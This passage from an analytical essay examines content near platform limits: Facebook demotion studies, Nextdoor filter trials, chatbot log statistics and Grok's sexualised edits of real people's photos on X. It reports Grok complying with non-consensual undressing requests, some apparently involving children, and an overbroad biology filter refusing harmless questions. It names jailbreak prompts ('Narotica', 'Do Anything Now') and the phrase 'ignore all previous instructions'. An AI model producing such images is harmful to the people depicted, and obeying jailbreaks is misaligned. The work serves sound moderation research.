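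For 2024, Rogers and Koronska counted an outlet as borderline if the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check labelled it extreme right, extreme left, or a source of conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. These outlets received 0.7% of engagements (330,723 of 47.2 million) between January and early November. Their share reached 6.2% in April and had dropped to about 0.1% by October. Infowars accounted for 91% of the April figure.

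These totals show that very little activity in 2024 involved borderline material, but they leave some of it out. About twenty of the hundred YouTube videos with the most engagement came from channels that Rogers and Koronska considered borderline, and these videos had roughly 200,000 engagements on Facebook. The rating site does not rate individual YouTube channels, so the borderline total excludes those engagements. Adding them would raise the share to about 1.1%.

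Rogers and Koronska labelled whole outlets rather than individual posts, so their figures do not test whether borderline posts get more engagement than milder ones. A mild article on Infowars counts as borderline, while a gruesome photo in a mainstream newspaper does not. They also report total engagement rather than engagement per link, so a small share could come from a few very popular links or from many unpopular ones.

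The decline since 2016 could have happened without any loss of interest, because people cannot react to posts they don't see. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Meta announced plans to show people less political content in general. Rogers and Koronska cautiously suggest that Meta's moderation explains the weak performance of borderline outlets.

A dispute from 2020 illustrates how posts can get high engagement but relatively few views. The *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose began listing the ten Facebook links with the most engagement each day on Twitter, and right-wing commentators often dominated the list. Facebook replied that these were not the posts most people saw, and began to publish reports on its most viewed posts, which were more mainstream and sometimes resembled spam. Both lists could be accurate, since a commentator with a modest but enthusiastic audience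 can get more reactions than a bland post that millions of people scroll past. Meta has since closed CrowdTangle, the tool Roose used to make his list, which has made such comparisons harder.

### Deleting comments and hiding them

Zuckerberg's remedy assumes that users respond when their posts reach fewer people. The best evidence on this comes from Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, who measured what users did after Facebook hid one of their comments and after it deleted one.

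Facebook is much more likely to act on a comment that scores above the threshold, but other systems exempt some of these comments, and Facebook removes some lower-scoring ones after users report them. The researchers therefore divided the change in later rule-breaking at the threshold by the change in the probability of the penalty. For example, if crossing the threshold makes deletion 50 percentage points more likely and later violations drop by 0.06 per user, each deletion prevents 0.12 violations on average.

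Deletion, which came with a warning, had about that effect in the first week, but hiding had no detectable effect. For people with no recent violations, the estimated effect of hiding was an increase of 0.007 violations, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.011 to 0.026. This estimate is based on more than 700,000 users and is precise enough to make an effect even a tenth as large as deletion's unlikely, at least at the threshold where Facebook hides comments.

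Deletion also affected other people in the conversation. In threads that had 20 or fewer comments, deleting a comment reduced the number of later comments by about 13, from an average of 28 in threads just below the threshold. It also prevented nearly one further violation per thread, mostly by people other than the original author. Hiding again made no difference. One of the study's three authors worked at Meta, which supplied the data.

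The comparison suggests that a warning matters, but it cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the deletion. The two penalties differ not only in whether the author knows about them but also in what readers can see. Deletion removes the comment for everyone, while readers can still see a hidden comment if they choose to see all comments. The penalties also apply to comments with different scores.

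### The Nextdoor trials

Randomised trials offer stronger evidence, and Nextdoor, a social network where neighbours join under their real names, has run two large ones. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) analysed 100,000 members from each. Both trials hid offensive material from half of the members and showed everything to the other half.

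| | 2022 trial | 2023–24 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Material filtered | Comments | Posts and comments in the newsfeed |
| Trigger | A member's report and a high score from Nextdoor's model | A high toxicity score soon after posting |
| Cut in views of offensive material | 12% (comments) | 95% (posts) |
| Offensive share of what unfiltered members saw | About 1 comment in 150 | About 1 post in 1,700 |

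The first filter was weak because it acted only after someone reported a comment, by which time many people had already read it. The second scored material almost immediately with Perspective, a Google tool that rates how toxic a text is.

Neither filter significantly changed how often members visited, how much they read or how much they posted, and members wrote as many offensive posts and comments as before. Among the other outcomes, the only change was a very slight drop in the average toxicity of the comments people saw in the second trial, which was to be expected because the filter was removing toxic comments.

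If Zuckerberg is right that borderline content drives engagement, removing it should reduce engagement, but the drop may be too small to detect when such content is rare. The last row of the table, calculated from the trials' averages, suggests that this is why the number of visits stayed stable. When only one post in 1,700 is offensive, even a filter that removes 95% of offensive posts barely changes the feed. Each of those posts could be several times as engaging as an ordinary one without visibly affecting the total.

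The trials could also miss modest effects. Grüning and Katsaros calculate that the trials could reliably detect a change of 0.02 standard deviations. Members differed so much in how often they visited that this equals about 0.9 visits on an average of 12, or roughly 7%, and a platform would care about a much smaller loss.

We can learn even less about authors from the results, because Nextdoor assigned the filter by viewer. If a member of either group wrote an offensive post, it disappeared from the feeds of the filtered group and stayed in the feeds of the unfiltered group. Authors in both groups therefore lost the same share of their audience, so comparing them cannot show whether losing an audience discourages them. The trials test whether seeing less offensive material leads people to write less of it, and apparently it doesn't.

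Grüning and Katsaros attribute the lack of change to the filter's secrecy and recommend telling authors when a platform hides their posts. The recommendation is reasonable, but it is based on the Facebook study and other research into warnings and explanations, because neither Nextdoor trial included a group of authors who were notified. Nextdoor designed the filters and supplied the data, while the researchers controlled the analysis and the decision to publish.

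### Can authors respond to a demotion nobody told them about?

Authors who receive no notice might still change course if their provocative posts keep reaching fewer people than their mild ones, even if they don't know that any policy exists. This pattern is hard to detect because, as Gillespie points out, there is no normal reach to compare a post with. A post's audience depends on who happened to see it early, what else people were posting and what was in the news. Users who suspect a penalty look for drops in advertising revenue or ask others to find a post and comment on it. They also develop theories about "shadowbanning", their term for penalties that platforms don't disclose.

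Whether an author could detect that their borderline posts are being demoted depends on how often they post. As a rough calculation, suppose the reach of an author's posts typically varies by a factor of about three in either direction, and a demotion halves it. The author would need about 22 borderline posts and 22 mild ones before the difference in reach was twice its standard error, the usual minimum for telling a real difference from chance. A news site could publish that many in a day or two, but someone who occasionally comments on a neighbour's post might never do so.

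Zuckerberg's incentive argument is therefore more plausible for professional publishers than for ordinary users, but the existing studies mostly examine ordinary users. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked at what individuals did after a single hidden comment, which is far too little for anyone to detect a pattern. None of these studies tracked publishers before and after Facebook began to demote borderline posts, so they don't show whether demotion leads publishers, the group most likely to respond, to post less borderline content.

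People who do know about a penalty can adjust quite precisely. Heldt interviewed eleven Instagram users whose pictures the platform had removed, nine of them under its ban on nudity. They became more careful afterwards, for example by blurring body parts, editing out nipples, or posting fewer nudes. Blurring is the sort of small change that produces bunching. Eleven interviews can't show how common this is, and Heldt does not present them as representative.

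### From demotion for everyone to personalised ranking

Meta no longer applies the remedy in its original form. The change log of its *Content Distribution Guidelines* records the changes. In December 2021 the company added demotions for hostile speech that came close to breaking its rules. It also stopped demoting content linked to conspiracy networks that incite violence, because it had begun to remove that content. In June 2023 it stopped demoting borderline posts about vaccines. In October 2023 it deleted the guideline on borderline content "because we take a personalized ranking approach to this type of content". It removed fourteen more guidelines in July 2025, including those on sensationalist health posts and on posts that spread suspiciously fast.

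Under the newer approach, Meta may still reduce the reach of a sexually suggestive photo, a gory image or borderline hate speech, but only "for those who prefer not to see it", according to its *Types of Content We Demote*. Zuckerberg had already proposed in his note that people see less borderline content by default and that those who wanted more could change the setting.

Personalised ranking protects viewers who dislike borderline posts, but it does much less to discourage authors from posting them. When Facebook demoted a borderline post for everyone, its author lost some of the viewers most likely to enjoy it. Under personalised ranking, the author loses mainly viewers who would not have enjoyed the post anyway, and can still gain by posting borderline content for the rest.

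Because of the change, it also matters how Meta works out what people prefer. If it relies on clicks, it will keep showing borderline posts to the people Zuckerberg described, who engage with such posts but later say they dislike them. Asking people directly would avoid this problem, but many users never express a preference.

### What carries over to chatbots

Facebook users react to posts that other people wrote and a ranking system selected, whereas a chatbot user writes the request and is usually the only person who reads the answer. This makes one of Zuckerberg's findings much less relevant to chatbots. People may well stop to look at an unpleasant post in their feed, but few will ask for something they would rather not see. Users might still regret a request later or find the answer more disturbing than they expected.

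A private chat also has no recommender that turns a small difference in interest into a large difference in engagement. If people are 1.5 times as likely to send another message after an answer near the limit, the difference in the logs should be about that size. A private chat has no audience either, unless the output appears in public, as Grok's images do on X.

Enforcement also differs, because authors don't see a demotion, while chatbot users normally see a refusal. The closest parallel to a refusal in the Facebook data is deletion with a warning, which did change what people wrote. The chatbot equivalent of a demotion would be a deliberately vague answer with no explanation. The results for hidden comments suggest that users would not respond to something they hadn't noticed, but chatbot users read the answers, so they have a better chance of noticing that something is missing.

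On a social network, high engagement with posts close to the rules can come from viewers, authors or the ranking system, and the available data rarely separate them. In a private chat with an AI model, nobody else supplies the material, so many near-limit requests would have to come from users, including any who had changed their requests after a refusal. Providers can look for those requests directly in their chat logs.

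## Chat logs: how much demand lies near the limits

Public evidence on what people ask text models for comes mainly from two large chat logs, a study of traffic on a paid platform, and providers' published summaries of their own users. Estimates of sexual use range from under 0.1% to about 10% of conversations, depending on the service and the counting method. These figures measure only topics, and a request on a sensitive topic can be far inside or far outside a model's limits.

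### The two public logs

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a free website where visitors could try 25 models between April and August 2023. The conversations came from about 210,000 internet addresses, and almost half were with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model. Visitors could compare two models' answers side by side, so some of them were testing the models and had no task of their own.

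Zheng and colleagues ran every message through OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flagged a message from the user or the model in 54,427 conversations, or 5.4%. Of these, 62% had a flag for sexual content, 39% for harassment, 17% for violence, 7% for hate and under 2% for self-harm. Some conversations had flags in several categories.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the other log, *WildChat*, by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to the end of April 2024 in exchange for permission to publish the chats. It contains over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses, most often in the United States, Russia and China. OpenAI's classifier flagged 6.05% of user messages, and 88.5% of those were sexual. A second classifier, Detoxify, flagged 8.12% of user messages, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one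 classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each classifier misses many toxic messages.

These models are long out of date, and neither site attracted typical users. In ShareGPT, an older collection of ChatGPT conversations, the same classifier flagged only 0.16% of user messages. The share in WildChat was almost forty times higher, so the way researchers collect a log can affect the flagged share more than anything else about the log.

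### Erotic fiction and heavy users

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) used a language model to classify WildChat's 573,453 English conversations. The model labelled 34% as requests for fiction and 10% as sexually explicit, and about nine in ten of the explicit conversations were fiction. Gupta and colleagues labelled 300 conversations by hand, and compared with those labels, the model found 69% of the explicit conversations and 84% of its explicit labels were correct. Correcting for both errors gives an explicit share of about 12%, but a sample of 300 contains too few explicit conversations for a precise correction.

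Two percent of the users who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and one person started nearly the same fan-fiction scene thousands of times over several months. If each user counts only once, fiction falls from 34% of conversations to 7.1%. Gupta and colleagues don't give this figure for explicit material, but if it fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 10% to about 2%.

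A provider needs the share of conversations to estimate how many mistakes its filter will make, because the filter can err on each of a heavy user's thousands of conversations. It needs the share of users to estimate how many people a stricter limit would affect.

### What a moderation score measures

*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of whether refusals drive users away, reports how many conversations open with a message that scores above 0.01 on OpenAI's 0-to-1 moderation scale. In the LMSYS log, the share ranged from 5.7% for Claude 1 to 34.2% for Vicuna-33B. It was higher still in three samples of general English traffic from a later, larger release of WildChat. The last column is calculated from Kireyev's counts.

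| Model | Period | Conversations per user | First messages above 0.01 | Refused, of those above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Aug–Oct 2024 | 1.6 | 39.2% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Aug 2024–Apr 2025 | 2.2 | 48.0% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Apr–Jul 2025 | 5.4 | 81.6% | 1.8% |

GPT-4.1 mini answered more than 98% of the messages above the cutoff, so the 82% of its requests that scored above the cutoff did not all lie near its limits. The cutoff is so low that a medical exam question about a facial nerve scored above it. But many of these messages scored much higher than the cutoff, with a median of 0.40 for GPT-4.1 mini. Heavy users may explain part of the rise, since the number of conversations per user more than tripled between the first sample and the last. The refusal rates are rough, because they depend on which AI judge counts the refusals. The first judge counted 978 refusals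 by GPT-4o mini and a second counted 339, which would cut the model's refusal rate to under 5%.

A moderation score measures how confident a classifier is that a text belongs to a category, not how close the text comes to breaking a policy. A classifier can be almost certain that a love scene that the policy allows is sexual. A polite request for help with a dangerous virus might score close to zero, because none of the categories reported for these logs covers biology.

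Kireyev's refusal rates show that the score is only a loose guide to what a model will refuse. Of the first messages in the highest-scoring tenth, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 11%, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 42%, and the Turbo version released two months later refused 26%. A message with a score of 0.6 could therefore be well within one model's limits and close to another's.

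The open release of the larger WildChat dataset leaves out content that the moderation classifier flagged, so researchers who use it may miss a cluster of requests near a limit. Kireyev used the restricted version, which keeps this content.

### Role-play on OpenRouter

More recent data come from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to hundreds of models through one account. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) without seeing the text. They identified topics using an automatic classifier that OpenRouter ran on about 0.25% of prompts, all from users who had agreed to this in exchange for a discount.

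From May to November 2025, role-play made up about 52% of the tokens processed by open models, which anyone can download and run. Adult content accounted for 15.4% of role-play tokens across open and closed models together. Multiplying the two figures would not give the adult share for open models, because adult content may be more common in role-play on open models than on closed ones.

The classifier probably misses some adult material because it reads only the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. A role-play prompt may open with character descriptions and reach the explicit scene much later.

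Counting tokens gives long conversations too much weight, because an app typically resends the whole history with each new message. Suppose each exchange adds 300 tokens. Twenty separate one-exchange chats use 6,000 tokens, while one chat of twenty exchanges uses 300 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 63,000. If role-play chats are longer than average, their share of tokens will be larger than their share of conversations or users.

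Heavy use of models for role-play is also weak evidence of demand near their limits. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models attract role-play partly because they have fewer content filters. If so, much of that role-play may be far from anything those models would refuse.

### What providers report

Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional conversations listed sexual and romantic role-play as one of its categories. According to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), such role-play made up less than 0.1% of conversations with Claude, and emotional conversations of all kinds made up 2.9%. Gupta and colleagues therefore go too far in Anthropic's case when they complain that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotic content.

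The 0.1% figure could be misleadingly low for two reasons. The study counted personal exchanges that people started for emotional or psychological reasons, so a request for an explicit short story might not have been counted. Anthropic also trains Claude to discourage sexual role-play, which gives people who want it a reason to go elsewhere.

The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reports that OpenAI's researchers found 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations were about relationships and personal reflection. That category could include requests for advice about a divorce, while a request for erotica might count as creative writing. Gupta and colleagues suspect that both companies have included erotic conversations in broader categories like these.

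Anthropic and OpenAI both published new figures in 2026. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* found that personal use grew from 35% to 42% of conversations in the Claude app between November 2025 and February 2026. Its *Economic Index June 2026 report* introduced a classifier that labels what each conversation produced. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* covers consumer accounts but not business or education products. *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, also from OpenAI, put multimedia use at 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image generator in April.

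None of these figures shows how much demand lies near the limits, because "personal use" covers both a recipe and an explicit story, and "multimedia" covers both a birthday card and an image that the model almost refused to make. Both companies already label conversations automatically, so they could add a severity rating and the refusal rate for each topic.

### Companion communities on Reddit

People also post publicly about their use of AI. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) used three language models to sort 5,504 posts from Reddit communities about AI companions, such as the apps Replika and Character.AI. Of these, 970 were mainly about the poster's relationship with their own bot. Only 73 of those 970, or 7.5%, were mainly about sex, compared with 452 about companionship and 445 about romance.

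Private use could be much more sexual than this. Fabes notes that some of the communities ban explicit material and that people may not want to discuss their sex lives with strangers. Each post also received only one main topic, so a post about a romance that included sex would count as romance. The search phrases Fabes used to find posts may have lowered the figure further, because they included "soulmate" and "bond with" but nothing sexual.

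Even an unbiased sample of posts would measure what people want to talk about rather than what they ask a bot to do. Someone who has uneventful erotic chats every night may have no reason to post, while a single software bug can prompt dozens of complaints.

### People choose services by their limits

The figures vary so much between services partly because people choose services that allow what they want. Suppose that 1,000 of 103,000 people want explicit fiction. A strict service has 100,000 users, 100 of whom want it, and a permissive service has the other 3,000 users, 900 of whom want it. The share is 0.1% on the strict service and 30% on the permissive one, but just under 1% overall, which can't be worked out from either service's log alone.

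The LMSYS data contain some direct evidence of sorting. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, looked at how often the moderation classifier flagged users' messages for harassment or hate. They separated each user's opening message, which a model's answers cannot have provoked, from later ones. Across 24 models, the rate ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% for opening messages, but only from 0.34% to 2.26% for later ones. They conclude that most of the difference between models came from who used them.

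Repeated prompts exaggerate the range. For opening messages, removing duplicates cuts the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest from about 36 to 15. Users can also sort themselves among models only when they choose one, and the log doesn't record whether they chose or the website assigned a model at random.

Zheng and colleagues' counts suggest that sorting affects other kinds of content too. The classifier flagged a user's message in 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B, but in only 3% of those with the smaller Vicuna-13B. The smaller model was the default, so its users included everyone who hadn't picked a model, while users of the larger one had to choose it. A few heavy users could also produce such a gap, which can't be ruled out because the log has no user identifiers.

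OpenRouter's users choose their models too. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of the tokens that Anthropic's models processed there, and role-play made up very little. On models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, role-play and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of tokens. The closed models' share of role-play fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late in the year. The models' limits are one possible reason for these patterns, but users also care about price and writing quality, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

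Other people stay with a strict service but never make the request because they expect a refusal, so their demand doesn't appear in the logs. A low refusal rate can therefore mean either that few people want forbidden material or that people have learned not to ask for it.

### Sex, violence, security and biology

Sexual content dominates the figures partly because the classifiers are designed to detect it. Zeng and colleagues found that OpenAI's classifier flagged 3.65% of user messages for any reason, and 2.58% as sexual, in the English part of the LMSYS log. Sexual requests also range fairly continuously from a kiss to the most explicit scene, so some are bound to fall close to the line wherever a provider draws it.

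Violence flags are harder to interpret. About 1% of LMSYS conversations were flagged for violence, but a battle in a fantasy novel and a threat against a neighbour can both trigger a flag. Most models will write the battle, so the number of flags gives little idea of how many requests are close to a refusal.

The moderation figures don't measure requests about computer security. Most requests in the LMSYS log concerned coding and software, and some could help an attacker as well as a defender, but a classifier for sex, hate and violence isn't designed to flag them. It also misses many jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model to ignore its rules), because a phrase such as "ignore all previous instructions" contains nothing offensive.

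How much biology demand lies near the limit can depend on how cautious the provider is. When Anthropic narrowed its biology filter for Fable 5, for example, many harmless questions moved inside the boundary, although users wanted to know the same things as before. A broad rule creates most of the near-limit demand in biology, whereas users' own tastes probably matter more for sexual content, and a single figure for all topics would hide this difference.

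### How the logs bear on the three claims

In Kireyev's data, users with riskier prompts were less likely to continue the conversation, whether or not the model refused. This suggests that requests near a limit are less engaging, but some people get what they want from one answer, and others start again in a new chat. Gupta and colleagues found that the most active 2% of fiction users reused nearly identical opening prompts 69% of the time. Counting messages per conversation could make these users look barely engaged, so a better measure would include whether they came back.

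It is plausible that much of the demand for erotic fiction on some services lies near the limit, but the logs don't prove it. The clearest near-limit requests in WildChat are jailbreaks that worked only some of the time. Zhao and colleagues counted uses of seven popular jailbreak prompts copied from the internet. The most common, "Narotica", produced a toxic answer in 62% of its 3,903 uses. Only 211 users sent it, about 18 times each on average. "Do Anything Now" produced a toxic answer in 16% of its 2,337 uses. All seven together had fewer than 10,000 uses in a log of over a million conversations. This total is a minimum for near-limit requests, because most others would not use a famous jailbreak.

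The public logs also don't show whether limits cause requests to bunch near them, because none of these studies compares the severity of requests before and after a limit moved. WildChat comes closest to such a comparison. In April and May 2023, the models' messages were toxic more often than the users' messages. The models' rate fell sharply after June, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to OpenAI's 27 June model update.

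That update may well have moved the boundary, but the monthly figures only give the share of toxic messages. If users replaced very explicit requests with slightly milder ones, the classifier could have flagged both, and the share would have stayed the same. WildChat also had no GPT-4 traffic from July to October 2023, because the researchers suspended access to save money, so the mix of models, and perhaps of users, changed at almost the same time as the limit.

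### The analysis that would detect bunching

A provider could use its own logs to test whether requests bunch near a limit. It would pick a limit that changed on a known date, such as a decision to allow more explicit fiction, and randomly sample requests on that topic from before and after the change, including blocked prompts and retries. Raters who knew neither the date nor the outcome would judge how severe a fully compliant answer to each request would be. The provider would run the same prompts several times through both the old and new systems to locate the boundary in each period.

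The refusal rate in the logs cannot replace that last step, because it can change while the model stays the same. In Kireyev's sample of higher-scoring prompts, one fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 8.4% in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024, probably because users had started asking for different things.

The test itself is a comparison of two changes:

D = (a₁ − a₀) − (b₁ − b₀)

Here a₀ and a₁ are the shares of requests just inside the old limit before and after the provider loosened it. The shares b₀ and b₁ are for the same severity band in a similar topic whose limit did not change. Comparing the two topics removes any general shift in what people ask for. If the limit had no effect on requests, D should be close to zero. If people had been toning down their requests, D should be negative, because they no longer need to.

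In the earlier example, moving the limit cut band 4 from 110 to 80 of 1,275 requests, or from 8.6% to 6.3%. If nothing changed in the comparison topic, D would be −2.4 percentage points. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the provider would need about 2,000 rated requests from each period, each from a different user. If only 1% of requests concern the topic, it would have to search about 200,000 requests to collect each sample. Estimating the change in the comparison topic and allowing for rating errors would raise these numbers.

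The provider should run the main comparison on people who used the service in both periods. Otherwise, newcomers attracted by the looser limit would add severe requests and shrink band 4's share even if nobody had toned anything down. The provider should also separate existing users who had previously made milder requests on the topic from those who had never raised it. The first group may have been toning their requests down, while the second may have stayed silent because they expected a refusal.

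Publishing the results would not require releasing any conversations. Outside researchers could check for bunching using only the number of requests and refusals in each severity band before and after the change.

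## Grok's image edits on X: a limit that moved in public view

Public chat logs rarely span a known date when a model's limits changed. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, came closer to providing such a record in the winter of 2025–26. Grok answers users publicly on X, the social network that xAI owns. A user can tag its account under another person's photo and ask for a change, and Grok replies with the edited image. In late December, people began using this feature on a huge scale to sexualise photos of real people, most of them women. X restricted the feature twice in the next two weeks, while several groups counted the images.

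This is the closest public case to a natural experiment on refusal boundaries, but it is a messy one because the ease of making an image, the publicity and the limit itself all changed within a few weeks.

### From a new feature to a block

In August 2025 xAI gave Grok's own website a "spicy mode" that could generate nudity, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms. On X, requests to undress people in photos increased through December. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, found that the trend may have started with adult-content creators who asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves as marketing, KEYT reports. Almost immediately, other users made similar requests about women who did not appear to have consented.

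The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the new photo-editing feature to 29 December. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok's account published 311,762 images in the nine days before that post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December. The feature and the post came too close together to tell which caused the fourteenfold rise.

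X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January (some reports say 9 January) and announced a block on revealing edits on 14 January. The table shows what each step changed.

| Period | Who could get images from Grok's X account | Revealing edits of real people there | Grok's own app and website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late December to 8 January | Everyone | Granted | Nudity and sexual acts available |
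| 8 to 14 January | Paying users | No announced change | No announced change |
| From 14 January | Paying users | Mostly refused for bikinis, still granted for leotards and one-piece swimsuits | Sexual content still available |

The block on editing photos applied to all users, including those who paid. But X blocked users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear only in places where such images are illegal, according to its statement quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026).

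The December change permitted the images and also made them easier to produce. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that someone who wanted such a picture used to have to find a tool, obtain a photo, generate the image in private and then publish it somewhere. On X, one public reply replaced all four steps. Part of the surge may therefore have come from people who would not have gone to that trouble before, whatever the limit allowed.

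### Which requests broke a rule

xAI and X already had written rules against the worst of these images. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibited users from violating a person's privacy, depicting people "in a pornographic manner" or sexualising children. X's *Private Content* rules prohibited sharing intimate media without the person's permission, and covered some digitally manipulated images. But the system enforced little of this. AI Forensics found that Grok granted simple, direct requests, so users did not have to get around any safeguard.

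A request to put a clothed adult in a bikini was thus well within what Grok allowed in practice. The edit could humiliate the person in the photo, but the ban on pornography did not clearly cover it. Requests for sexual acts did break xAI's policy, yet Grok still produced some of those images. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported on 2 January that sexualised images of children also appeared to violate the policy. Such images can be illegal to make or share.

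In Britain it is a crime to share AI-generated images that expose a person's breasts or buttocks without consent, even through underwear or transparent clothing. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), which investigates online abuse, notes in *Grok'd* that this was the most common kind of image in its data. Sharing a picture could therefore be illegal in Britain even though Grok had produced it and xAI's policy did not specifically mention that kind of image. A later version of the policy, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, explicitly prohibits "undressing or nudifying real persons".

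Most bikini requests in early January were close to the limits of the law and of many people's sense of decency, but they weren't near Grok's working limit, because it also granted much more explicit requests. X didn't tighten that limit until mid-January, when it moved it just far enough to rule out bikinis.

### How many images were sexualised?

In *Grok Unleashed*, the first AI Forensics report, Bouchaud (2026) examined 20,000 images that Grok made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. A Google vision model classified 53% of the images as showing someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and a manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions.

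The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images and classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images and another to judge whether each image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. Their deliberately conservative estimate was at least 41%.

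| Count | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Anyone in revealing clothing or a sexual position, or covered in suggestive fluid | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |

The estimates differ mostly because they count different people. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample, so about 43% of all the images showed a woman dressed that way. The Independent attributes to CCDH an estimate of almost two million sexualised images of women, which would be at most 43% of 4.6 million. Both shares are very close to the *Times* estimate, and men account for most of the rest of CCDH's 65%.

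Sampling error matters much less than these definitions. With 20,000 images, it would move CCDH's 65% by less than one percentage point either way. CCDH's estimate for children, 23,338 images, is less certain because it is extrapolated from 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could add further error.

CCDH did not see the original photos or the requests, so it could not tell whether a picture was an edit, whether the original was already revealing, or whether the person in it had agreed. All three counts also cover only images that Grok posted, so they leave out any requests it refused.

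CIR looked at requests instead, and found about 1,640 for altered images in one hour on 7 January. Of these, 1,168 concerned women and 457 concerned men. CIR classed 98% of the requests about women and 66% of those about men as sexualised. The requests about men more often aimed to ridicule. CIR searched for particular keywords, so these percentages are weak evidence about requests in general. The sample was also small compared with the roughly 20,000 images an hour that Grok posted on average in those nine days.

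### After the restrictions

When AI Forensics repeated its measurement on 13 and 14 January, the share of images with minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. This is the best before-and-after comparison available, because the same organisation made both measurements. The fall means that the ratio of such images to all others dropped by about 90%.

Most of the fall came before X announced its block. By then the paywall had been in place for several days, and the share of images generated by paying users had risen from 22% to nearly 100%. A paywall reduces the number of images, but it changes the share of revealing ones only if paying users request different things from other users. For the paywall alone to explain the drop, no more than 10% of paying users' images could have shown minimal attire in December, against about 65% of everyone else's. X more likely began filtering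 requests before it said so, and AI Forensics reads the figures the same way. Fading novelty and the threat of prosecution may also have contributed.

Fontana and colleagues began collecting data a month later, sampling just over two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They did this by having ten accounts check Grok's replies page at random times. Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of the conversations, and the pictures were still available in 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 cases in which the user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. One of the researchers reviewed all of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with available pictures. Excluding 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94%.

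The 53% and 3% figures count different things, so they don't show that abuse fell. Bouchaud's 53% includes any image that showed minimal attire, even harmless beach photos, while the 3% from Fontana and colleagues includes only images that a user had explicitly asked Grok to sexualise. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether abuse rose or fell. Their count also depended heavily on human checking, since the reviewer rejected 42% of what the model had flagged.

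The number of images seems to have fallen too. At least a quarter of the posts that mentioned Grok in late December asked for an image, but only 2.5% of the conversations in the later sample contained one. This compares requests with results, so it is rough, but the difference is large.

The restrictions had less effect away from the public account. Nine Reuters reporters gave the Grok chatbot fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person pictured had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 at the end of the month. With so few attempts, the fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time.

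Grok explicitly rejected requests as inappropriate in only seven cases. Otherwise it gave no answer, showed a generic error or drew a different person, and the reporters could not always tell why. A user who gets an error message may try the same request again without knowing that it crossed a limit.

AI Forensics also analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok from around 19 January. The "overwhelming majority" contained nudity or sexual activity, and the content was far more explicit than the images on X. The brief does not give an exact share or explain how the conversations were selected, so the finding shows that people could obtain such content but not how typical it was. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Grok refused when a journalist tried to generate a sexual image on 20 January, so it was still hard to tell where the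 limit was.

### Did requests gather just inside the limit?

Some of the evidence looks like bunching near the limit. Conger and colleagues noticed that, after the block, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Among the abusive conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, 60.4% included a request to make clothing more revealing, 54.1% a request for a sexualised outfit, and only 5.2% a request for swimwear. A conversation could fall into more than one category. People who wanted bikinis, or something more explicit, may have settled for outfits that the filter allowed.

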